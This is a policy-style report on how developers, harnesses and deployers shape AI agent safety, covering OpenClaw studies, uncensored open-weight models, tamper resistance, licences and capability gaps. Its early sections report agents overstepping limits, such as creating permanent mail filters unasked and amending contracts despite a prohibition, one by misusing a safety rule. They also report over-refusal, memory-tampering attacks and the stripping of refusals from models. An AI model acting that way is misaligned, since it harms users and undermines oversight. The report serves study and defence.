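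Some of the harm came from agents doing more than anyone had asked. When asked to clean up a mailbox once, Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent mail filters. In another task, a legal document prohibited amending contracts until clients had been told. In OpenClaw, GLM-5 amended them anyway in 67% of runs, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. In Claude Code, however, Sonnet noticed the restriction, misapplied one of the added safety rules to justify ignoring it, and amended all five contracts.

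A low rate of unsafe actions can also reflect excessive caution. GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs in OpenClaw after it received a warning that authentication was switched off on the simulated services, but it continued when it received the same warning in Codex.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model stops to ask. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, they connected OpenClaw to live email and payment accounts and counted a request for confirmation as a safe outcome. Four closed models took harmful actions without asking first, at rates ranging from 10% for Opus 4.6 to 36.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers tampered with the agent's stored memory, persona or skills, the average rate rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Opus remained the most cautious model, but its rate at least tripled.

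Deployers can use the same files to make an agent more careful. When nobody had tampered with the files, adding safety principles to the agent's operating rules cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 26.7% to 13.3%. A security skill with a checklist to complete before each action cut it to 1.7%. The trained habit of checking in carries over to OpenClaw, but text that the harness loads in every session can strengthen or largely override it.

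### Open and closed models

Studies of unmodified models give mixed evidence on whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones, although developers can't correct open-weight models after release.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts*, tested nine models in OpenClaw on 42 cases, where a score of 1 meant the attack fully succeeded. Averaged across their six types of risk, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.70. The open-weight GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4 did worse, scoring between 0.83 and 0.89. Claude resisted the attacks better than these models, but it also scored lowest on completing the user's actual task.

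The strongest evidence of a divide between closed and open-weight models comes from *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether harmful content stored by an agent affects its later work. It ran six models in Claude Code with the most permissive settings. Attacks succeeded in about 1% to 25% of runs with the four closed models, but in 53% with the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and 54% with the open-weight MiniMax M2.5. Three of the closed models were Anthropic's, and running in Anthropic's own harness may have helped them. Attacks on the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, succeeded in 16.9% of runs in Claude Code but only 4% in OpenAI's Codex.

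The table lists these results alongside those of the other studies that report comparable percentages. The second row gives rates of unsafe actions, and the other rows give rates of successful attacks. The rows use different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Harness | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | OpenClaw | 40–75% (three models) | 61–68% (two) |
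| Li and colleagues | OpenClaw, with both added texts | 7–23% (five) | 23% (one) |
| Bai and colleagues | OpenClaw | 48–76% (two) | 31–81% (four) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 1–25% (four) | 53–54% (two) |

Claude models do well in most of these tests, and some open-weight models do badly. But the two groups overlap in OpenClaw, where Bai and colleagues found that the open-weight MiniMax M3 resisted attacks better than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while Kimi K2.6 did worse than both. A deployer seems to learn more from who trained a model, and for what, than from whether its weights are public.

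MiniMax M3 also shows the limits of training without help from the harness. In OpenClaw, it flagged a specific security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in 31.2%. GLM-5.2 flagged a risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in more than half. A harness could use such a warning to pause the next action until a person had reviewed it. If the harness lets the action through anyway, the developer's success in training the model to recognise risks does little to help the deployer.

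### Training models for unattended work

The tests above focus on the safe behaviour that developers want to preserve. Developers also want their models to be useful in harnesses, and some train them for the long, unsupervised jobs that OpenClaw makes possible.

In March 2026, for example, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched GLM-5-Turbo, a model for use in OpenClaw. According to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches GLM-5-Turbo model optimized for OpenClaw scenarios* (2026), the company said general models in OpenClaw tended to drift from their instructions, call tools unreliably and stall partway through long tasks. It therefore optimised the new model from the training phase onwards for using tools, following complex instructions and carrying out scheduled, continuous work. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5-Turbo*, advertises "Uninterrupted Long Tasks" and better handling of scheduled triggers.

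Z.ai also built ZClawBench to measure performance in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues describe it as a set of 116 tasks. Z.ai plainly expects people to run its models in this community harness, since it designed its own benchmark around it.

GLM-5-Turbo is not an open-weight model, and Product Hunt's launch page calls it Z.ai's first closed-source release. But the company's open models have similar aims. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes the open-weight GLM-5.2 as designed for coding and long-running agentic jobs. Alibaba's Qwen team also has its own benchmark, QwenClawBench, which uses OpenClaw as the harness. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) used that benchmark to evaluate models trained specifically to work inside harnesses. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have released their own editions of OpenClaw.

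Given these efforts, a deployer who lets a model run autonomously may be doing what the developer intended, not overriding a cautious developer. Someone who schedules GLM-5.2 to work through the night is using it much as Z.ai hoped. The developer's training still affects the model inside the harness, but it may encourage more autonomy rather than less.

Anthropic trains Claude to pause when a situation is ambiguous, while Z.ai advertises a model that keeps going. In principle, a model can learn to do both, recovering from a failed tool call but still asking before it deletes a folder. But a benchmark that rewards finished tasks may give little credit for stopping to ask. None of the safety studies above tested GLM-5-Turbo, so they can't show whether its extra training made it less likely to check in. A direct way to find out would be to run it and GLM-5 in the same version of OpenClaw and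 count how often each asks for consent before an irreversible action.

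## Can safeguards built into public weights survive people who want them gone?

The studies so far tested models as their developers released them. Users who have the weights can also change them, or download a copy that someone else has changed.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running a model can easily switch off the filters around it, such as a program that screens its answers. The best-known trained safeguard that stays in a downloaded copy is refusal, a model's learned tendency to turn down requests for things like malware. A small amount of further training can remove it because, according to Proud and Fram's *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), refusal training leaves the underlying ability in the weights. Somebody with enough data and computing power can undo any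 safeguard, so developers who publish weights can realistically hope only to increase the amount needed.

### How common are modified copies?

In 2025, Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), which covers such models in more detail, reports that the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so removal often seems to be incomplete.

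Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per original. Compression stores the weights less precisely so that a model can fit on a home computer. The people who strip out safeguards mostly leave compression to others, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The copies are spread across separate accounts, file formats and download services, so deleting an original leaves the model available. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its 936 releases still circulate.

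People are also publishing uncensored originals faster. The rate was about 89 a month until late 2025, and it rose to about 338 after a tool appeared that automates the work.

Uncensored models make up well under 1% of the more than 2.1 million public model repositories that *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted on Hugging Face in October 2025, though presumably a larger share of the language models. The September study's counts are approximate, because a language model sorted the search results and nobody measured its accuracy. Both studies are about models that refuse less, and neither shows whether an uncensored model running in OpenClaw is also less likely to check with the user before it deletes a folder.

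### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can train a finished model further to try to make its safeguards harder to undo. One approach includes simulated tampering in the training. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material while trying to leave everything else unchanged. To test the safeguards, researchers fine-tune the model on harmful data and count the steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) until the unwanted behaviour returns.

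People who design these defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples. But Casper and colleagues reviewed the published tests and found that even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, trained some models to keep refusing harmless test questions about films even after a particular kind of edit to the weights. After that edit, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. But fine-tuning defeated the refusal training in both groups by the first check, after only eight steps, so the test found no sign that preparing for the edit had also protected the models against fine-tuning.

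Safeguards can also fail by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tampering tests, notes that even benign fine-tuning can destabilise them and that evaluators often test only the original model. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails may therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, regard safety training as the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are public. Z.ai wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so at least one developer of open-weight models openly accepts that much depends on a safeguard others can weaken.

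### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering starts earlier. The developer removes dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns what is in them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). They filtered the training data to try to keep the models ignorant of biology that could help someone plan a biological attack, using related but fairly harmless topics as a stand-in. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. For the final phase of training, a gentler version used a classifier to check the flagged documents and keep those it judged harmless. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

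Simply picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, and their performance on unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

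The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times as much tampering as the best defences added after training could withstand, yet the models still showed substantial resistance. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A filtered model should therefore still lack this knowledge after a company adapts it for a harmless purpose.

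O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in filtering. Someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, though good training data may be harder to get. Producing the public dataset and tests for these stand-in topics cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble. The experiment also used small models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions or act as agents. Results seem to depend on how developers filter, since Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering made little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss.

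The weakness that matters most for agents is that a filtered model can use information it didn't learn in training, and an agent with web search routinely fetches documents. When the researchers gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

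O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the answer is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the agent, so the model adds little danger. That seems right for a single fact. For a long project, it also matters whether a model that lacks knowledge of the subject can choose useful searches. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

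### Removing one ability after training

A developer may discover a dangerous ability only after the model is finished, and retraining from scratch is expensive. Proud and Fram looked for a way to remove a chosen ability from a finished model that would withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact. They tested methods on harmless targets, including geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, in public models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of the methods they tried met all the requirements.

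Facts often survived in a form that direct questions didn't reveal. Two edited models refused all 159 geography questions. The researchers then had a weaker model suggest answers and asked the edited models a yes-or-no question about each one. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the edited models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This result is inconclusive because, over all 159 questions, the weaker model's favourite answer was right slightly more often than the edited models' choice. The evidence was clearer for another editing method, whose deepest edits made the models much worse at completing statements of the facts but still left them able to identify every correct answer in yes-or-no form.

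Perl was difficult to remove without harming other skills. When the researchers edited every layer of the model, its ability declined slowly and then collapsed. The share of problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. Three of five further runs damaged the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, before removing enough Perl. Editing a single layer was gentler and stopped cleanly in all five attempts, but eight training examples then restored at least half of the lost ability.

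Rounding can also weaken gentle edits, even without an attacker. Developers usually train a model with very precise numbers and publish it with less precise ones. If an edit changes a weight by less than about 0.2% to 0.4%, rounding can cancel the change. In two early runs, the measured effect on Perl was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version being trained. A developer could therefore test an edit successfully and then publish a model that has lost much of it.

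Proud and Fram also tried four methods of locating the exact weights or internal features behind a piece of knowledge, and none clearly beat less targeted editing. They conclude that a developer can't currently base the safety case for an open-weight model on this kind of removal alone. They used small models and harmless targets, such as knowledge of Perl, so other tests might give better results, but it would be surprising if hazardous skills in a much larger model were easier to isolate.

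The remaining option is to train the model so that a chosen ability can be removed before release. Some researchers steer the ability into a separate module, which the developer can then leave out. Leaving it out is a stronger safeguard than training the model to refuse, because anyone who wants the ability has to rebuild it. Tse and colleagues report that this method has worked only at small scale so far.

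### Is autonomy harder to withhold than knowledge?

A developer can leave hazardous virology out of a model and still have a good office assistant, but autonomy looks much harder to leave out. An agent can work through the night because it can plan, use tools and recover from a failed step, and people run agents because they can do these things. A model presumably learns to plan from code, instructions and ordinary text of all kinds, rather than from a small set of documents that a developer could filter out.

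The two main experiments are a poor comparison for testing this argument, although their results seem to support it, since filtering succeeded with biology and editing failed with Perl. Proud and Fram edited finished models and also failed to remove simple facts, while O'Brien and colleagues changed the training data. When each team intervened could explain the different results just as well as what it tried to remove. Neither study tried to remove planning or persistence.

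Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity is a tendency to behave in some way and needs no precise knowledge. They suggest that filtering works for technical facts because those come from a small number of documents, which can be removed. This explanation is still a hypothesis, though it fits the results they review.

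Autonomy is partly an ability and partly a propensity. Planning is a general ability, and the Perl experiment suggests that even a narrow skill is hard to separate from related ones. Continuing without asking is a propensity. Developers can train a model to pause, as Anthropic does, but filtering probably can't make that habit permanent, and further training can weaken it. Developers therefore have no durable way to limit autonomy in a model that is still useful as an agent.

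One good objection starts from Bengio and colleagues' finding that improvements in AI abilities increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A developer could therefore publish an early version of a model and keep the version trained for agent work private. Z.ai did something similar when it kept GLM-5-Turbo, its model for OpenClaw, closed. However, it also published GLM-5.2 for long-running jobs, and outsiders can add agent training to open models themselves, as the *OpenForgeRL* project did. Holding back the agent training means other people must spend time and money to add the ability, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

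The other objection is that dangerous knowledge can be just as hard to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend computers. Whether a developer can withhold something seems to depend on whether ordinary users would miss it, and most wouldn't miss the hazardous parts of virology.

It may also be possible to limit autonomy for particular dangerous tasks. Proud and Fram plan to test whether they can break the links between the steps of a hazardous procedure without removing the individual steps, many of which have good uses. If that worked, a model could still organise a month's invoices by itself but couldn't work through the hazardous procedure. For now the argument holds for general autonomy, though the evidence is mostly indirect.

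### Licences and how their terms get lost

Developers can also express their intentions in a licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes Responsible AI Licences, which let people use and modify a model but prohibit harmful uses. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma have their own licences, which restrict use and redistribution. Other developers choose ordinary open-source licences without such rules. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government can therefore run the gpt-oss models on disconnected, classified systems with no usage policy to negotiate.

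Even a strict licence may have little to do with autonomy. Xu and colleagues searched licences for use restrictions in areas such as military use, surveillance, malware and high-risk decisions. None of their categories covers how long an agent may run without supervision.

Licence terms also carry over to derived models less reliably than abilities do. When someone fine-tunes a model or merges it with another, the new model keeps much of the original's ability, but the licence restrictions appear with it only if its maker includes them again.

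Xu and colleagues traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with visible use restrictions, through up to ten steps of derivation. The share that still showed restrictions fell by about 41% with each step, a half-life of 1.31 steps. The researchers define a "governance horizon" as the depth at which at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to determine which restrictions apply, and they put it at seven steps.

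That number overstates how durable licences are. Only 38% of models one step from the source had clear enough evidence. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven.

Openness alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Xu and colleagues compared models with PyPI, a library of Python software whose packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Licences there became less restrictive over the first two steps and then levelled off. The comparison is rough because they scored software licences on a different scale. In their simulations, requiring every model's maker to declare a licence preserved more evidence than passing on the parent model's stated terms, since many model families have no stated terms to pass on.

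The study measured what people can work out from public pages, and it stresses that legal duties don't lapse after seven steps. But a deployer can't deliberately follow terms they can't find. Terms can also disappear when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed licences from training dataset to model to application, and found that 37.5% of the 87,639 fully documented chains lost at least one category of licence.

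Most users stay close to the original model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps of derivation away from the original. Licences with acceptable-use policies have also been taking download share from unrestricted ones. A typical user is therefore much more likely to see the developer's terms than the seven-step figure suggests, although those terms are often lost after a single step.

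### Ordinary users and determined ones

If the decorator from the earlier example downloads a model's official weights and doesn't modify them, the refusals, the trained caution and any gaps in the model's knowledge remain. The licence is also on the download page. The strong claim that developers have no say is therefore false for this user.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its emails may remove some of the developer's influence over the model without meaning to, and it may not notice unless it tests the model again.

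Not everyone who wants safeguards gone needs technical skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users who never modify weights to well-resourced actors comparable to a developer's own team. They note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Users can find such copies alongside ordinary models. One of the three busiest repackaging accounts identified by 10a Labs has published more than 26,000 models, about 6% of them uncensored. The decorator could choose an uncensored model with little more effort than an ordinary one.

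Refusals, trained caution and licence terms do little to stop people who want them gone. Filtering knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo, because restoring it takes suitable data and some expertise, but this matters less if the agent can look up what it needs. The developer's work on planning and tool use also carries over, because people who strip out a model's refusals usually want to keep its abilities. A model trained for long, unattended jobs therefore keeps that training after its safeguards are removed.

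## When a developer restricts a harness, can users switch to public weights?

Someone who runs a hosted model in a community harness depends on the model's developer to keep providing access. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate Claude plans in OpenClaw. They could pay more to keep using Claude there or switch to another model, including many with public weights. The best open-weight models are now roughly three to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the test, and the gap is most noticeable on long tasks.

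### How Anthropic changed the price of running OpenClaw

Anthropic designed its subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month, for people typing into a chat window. OpenClaw users had connected them to agents that could work around the clock. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin heard that Anthropic meant to stop this and tried to talk the company out of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that, by their own account, they delayed the change by only a week.

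That delay may explain why the first instructions for leaving Claude appeared before the restriction did. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), dated 27 March, told subscribers that Anthropic was limiting their access and showed them how to move their agents to open models.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the change on X late on Friday 3 April, and it took effect that weekend. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), people could still run Claude models in outside harnesses, but had to pay through the API or a pay-as-you-go system called "extra usage". Subscribers received a one-time credit worth one month of their plan. They could also ask for a full refund, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*.

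Cherny's stated reason was capacity: "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." That explanation is plausible. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) cites an estimate that a heavy user's agent can process 50 million tokens a day. In tests reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, 100 million tokens of Claude Opus cost about $85. At that rate, the heavy user would cost nearly $1,300 a month, over six times the $200 plan's price. The actual cost depends on the mix of input and output tokens, which are priced differently.

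Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, suspected another motive and accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own harness and then locking out open source. Anthropic's subscriptions did still cover Claude Code. But Cherny also contributed code to OpenClaw that lowered costs for people who now had to pay API rates, which would be odd if Anthropic wanted OpenClaw to fail.

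In May, Anthropic partly reversed the change. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes a new monthly credit that subscribers could spend in harnesses such as OpenClaw. According to Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, the terms Anthropic had announced for 15 June would give subscribers $20, $100 or $200 of credit depending on their plan. Once the credit ran out, users who allowed extra charges would pay API rates. By the same arithmetic, the largest credit would last the heavy user less than five days.

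### A price change and a safety ban

Anthropic didn't need anyone's agreement to do any of this. It announced the change one day and applied it to every subscriber the next, whatever version of OpenClaw they had, which no harness maintainer could do.

Deployers who paid API rates could still run the same model in the same harness with the same permissions, so the restriction did not change what an agent may do alone. The new price could affect autonomy indirectly, however. Unlike a flat fee, metered billing adds to the bill with every scheduled wake-up, which gives deployers a reason to run the agent less often or stop it sooner.

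Google's restrictions two months earlier were harsher on users. OpenClaw users had logged in through Antigravity, Google's AI coding platform, to get Gemini models at a subsidised price. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* reports that Google suspended many of them from Antigravity for breaking its terms of service, after their agents had strained its systems. PiunikaWeb (2026) found complaints from around 12 to 14 February, some from customers paying $250 a month, who had received no warning. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, on Google's forum, a user who had waited three weeks for a reply quoted the company's confirmation of the suspension. Steinberger said he would remove Antigravity support from OpenClaw.

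The two episodes show that a developer of hosted models can quickly make a harness expensive or shut out its users. They are weak evidence of how a safety ban would go, because neither company presented its decision as a judgement that OpenClaw was unsafe. A safety ban would also have to cover the API, where customers normally use their own programs, and some would presumably disguise OpenClaw as another program.

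### Moving an agent to another model

Hugging Face offered two routes, and both left OpenClaw in place. In the first, the deployer creates an access token, gives it to OpenClaw with one command and picks a model that an inference host runs. Hugging Face recommended GLM-5. The deployer can switch models later by editing one line in OpenClaw's settings.

The second route is self-hosting. The deployer installs llama.cpp, a free program for running models, downloads a compressed copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and sets OpenClaw to use that local copy. Hugging Face judged that this model works well with 32 gigabytes of memory. A stronger model would need much more expensive hardware.

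People who found this daunting could give the instructions to an agent they already had. Hugging Face suggested Claude Code among others, so people could use Anthropic's own product to replace Claude in OpenClaw.

Because the agent's memory, schedule and permissions are kept outside the model, the decorator from the earlier example could switch models in the afternoon and still have the invoices filed at two in the morning. But the switch would change everything that came from Anthropic's training. In the red-teaming study of nine models in OpenClaw, attacks succeeded much more fully against GLM-5 than against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A deployer who followed Hugging Face's advice to save money may well have ended up with an agent that was easier to hijack.

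The saving could be large. At the prices AISI used, the heavy user's workload would cost about $700 a month with GLM-5.2 and under $20 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Prices for open models can rise too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 16 August DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. But when weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the same model, so a customer who dislikes one seller's price or rules can try another. In April, Claude's users could change how they paid Anthropic, but they couldn't get a copy of Claude from a company that had no part in Anthropic's decision.

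### Which models OpenClaw's users run

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models and hosts, publishes some of the few usage figures for OpenClaw. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed these ten models as the most used on 4 December 2026, measured by tokens processed over the preceding 30 days.

| Model | Developer | Tokens (billions) | Share of the ten | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
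| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 3,030 | 35.6% | Public |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017) | DeepSeek | 1,540 | 18.1% | Unconfirmed |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 1,410 | 16.6% | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 965 | 11.3% | Unconfirmed |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 523 | 6.1% | Public |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 347 | 4.1% | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | DeepSeek | 216 | 2.5% | Public |
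| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0423) | DeepSeek | 187 | 2.2% | Public |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 164 | 1.9% | Public |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 125 | 1.5% | Closed |

Users can download the weights of Step 5 Preview from StepFun's *Step-5-Preview* collection on Hugging Face. The newsletter Interconnects lists GLM 5.3 Flash among open releases, and the research organisation Epoch AI classes GLM 5.3 as open-weight. The evidence for DeepSeek V4 Flash is weaker. Kimchi, a company blog, says it is available under the permissive MIT licence, and the table is based on the assumption that this also holds for the July revision.

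On that basis, models with public weights account for at least 48% of the tokens in the table. DeepSeek, MiniMax and NVIDIA have all published weights for earlier models. If they have also published weights for the four unconfirmed entries, the share is 98.5%. No Claude model is in the table.

OpenClaw's users were already moving to open models before Anthropic's restriction. China Innovation Watch reports that on 24 February, more than a month earlier, Chinese models processed 61% of the tokens going to OpenRouter's ten most used models. Four of the five most called models were MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all with public weights. These figures cover all of OpenRouter's traffic, not just OpenClaw's, though China Innovation Watch attributes the surge to OpenClaw.

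The ranking also doesn't show that people choose these models because the weights are public. StepFun released the weights of Step 5 Preview on 15 October, according to *阶跃Step 5 Preview权重开放* in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (2026). Three days earlier, when only hosted access was available, another of the newspaper's headlines had put the model among the four most used. Z.ai first offered GLM 5.3 Flash free under a different name, and users speculated about who had made it. Low prices probably explain much of the demand, and public weights help keep prices low by letting hosts compete.

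The figures also leave out self-hosted models and usage bought directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, because neither goes through OpenRouter. They never included Claude subscriptions. The Decoder thought in April that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic, which could be true even while Chinese models led on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* also ranks models by tokens, so one agent working all day can count for more than hundreds of people who ask for a morning briefing.

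Everyone counted in these figures uses a hosted model. Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Most of its users have therefore moved from one company's control to another's, though they can move again.

### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight model. This delay differs by subject.

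| Published | What it measures | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
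| December 2026 | General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The general figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* come from an index that combines many benchmarks. The four-month delay in May corresponded to eight points on that index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure for the delay, based on a different index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The measured delay is therefore shorter just after a major open-weight release than just before one. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier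 in private.

For hacking, AISI found that the delay had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch's October estimate is longer, but the delay may not have grown again, because the two organisations use different tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's hacking index, close to GPT-5.5's 162 from April but well below the leading closed models' 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

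For everyday agent work, a model three or four months old is usually good enough. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. Someone who was happy with Claude in the spring could have switched to a comparable model with public weights by late summer.

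### Why the gap matters more on long jobs

Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a five-step task they succeed 95% and 90% of the time, a difference a user might never notice. On a 100-step task they succeed 37% and 13% of the time. Real agents can often spot a mistake and recover, so these numbers exaggerate the problem. But an agent working unattended has to recover without human help.

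AISI's results fit this pattern. On the short tasks, which each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The long test discussed in most detail is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and it can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

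Mozilla approaches the matter through task length, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method: METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

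2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would put a comparable open model at around seven. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for jobs under eight hours and neither will for jobs over twelve. Those cutoffs are too sharp, because a model still fails about half the time on jobs at its 50% horizon, and closed models have improved since February. The ratio is more useful than the hours because it implies that there are always some longer jobs that closed models manage about half the time and open ones usually don't.

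Memory for long texts is part of the difficulty. An agent that works all night builds up a long history and has to find the right details in it. Mozilla cites a test of retrieving several facts from a million tokens of text, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

Epoch also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that no model was reliably good enough. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

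A deployer who leaves Claude over the price gives up little if the agent sorts mail, but more if it has to finish a week's work alone. If Anthropic had cut off OpenClaw completely for safety reasons, users with the most ambitious unattended projects would have lost the most, at least until open models caught up a few months later.

The remaining models can still do harm despite a few months' delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human direction. It did so by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per version.

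## Can the people who run agents be the ones held responsible?

The deployer seems like the natural person to hold responsible for what an agent does. They can move it from one model to another in an afternoon, and they choose its accounts and permissions, which actions need approval, and how long it runs.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing software Drupal, makes the general case in his July 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. He argues that people, not models, decide which data a model can reach and whether it may act without approval, and that when harm occurs, responsibility should fall on those who controlled the relevant choices.

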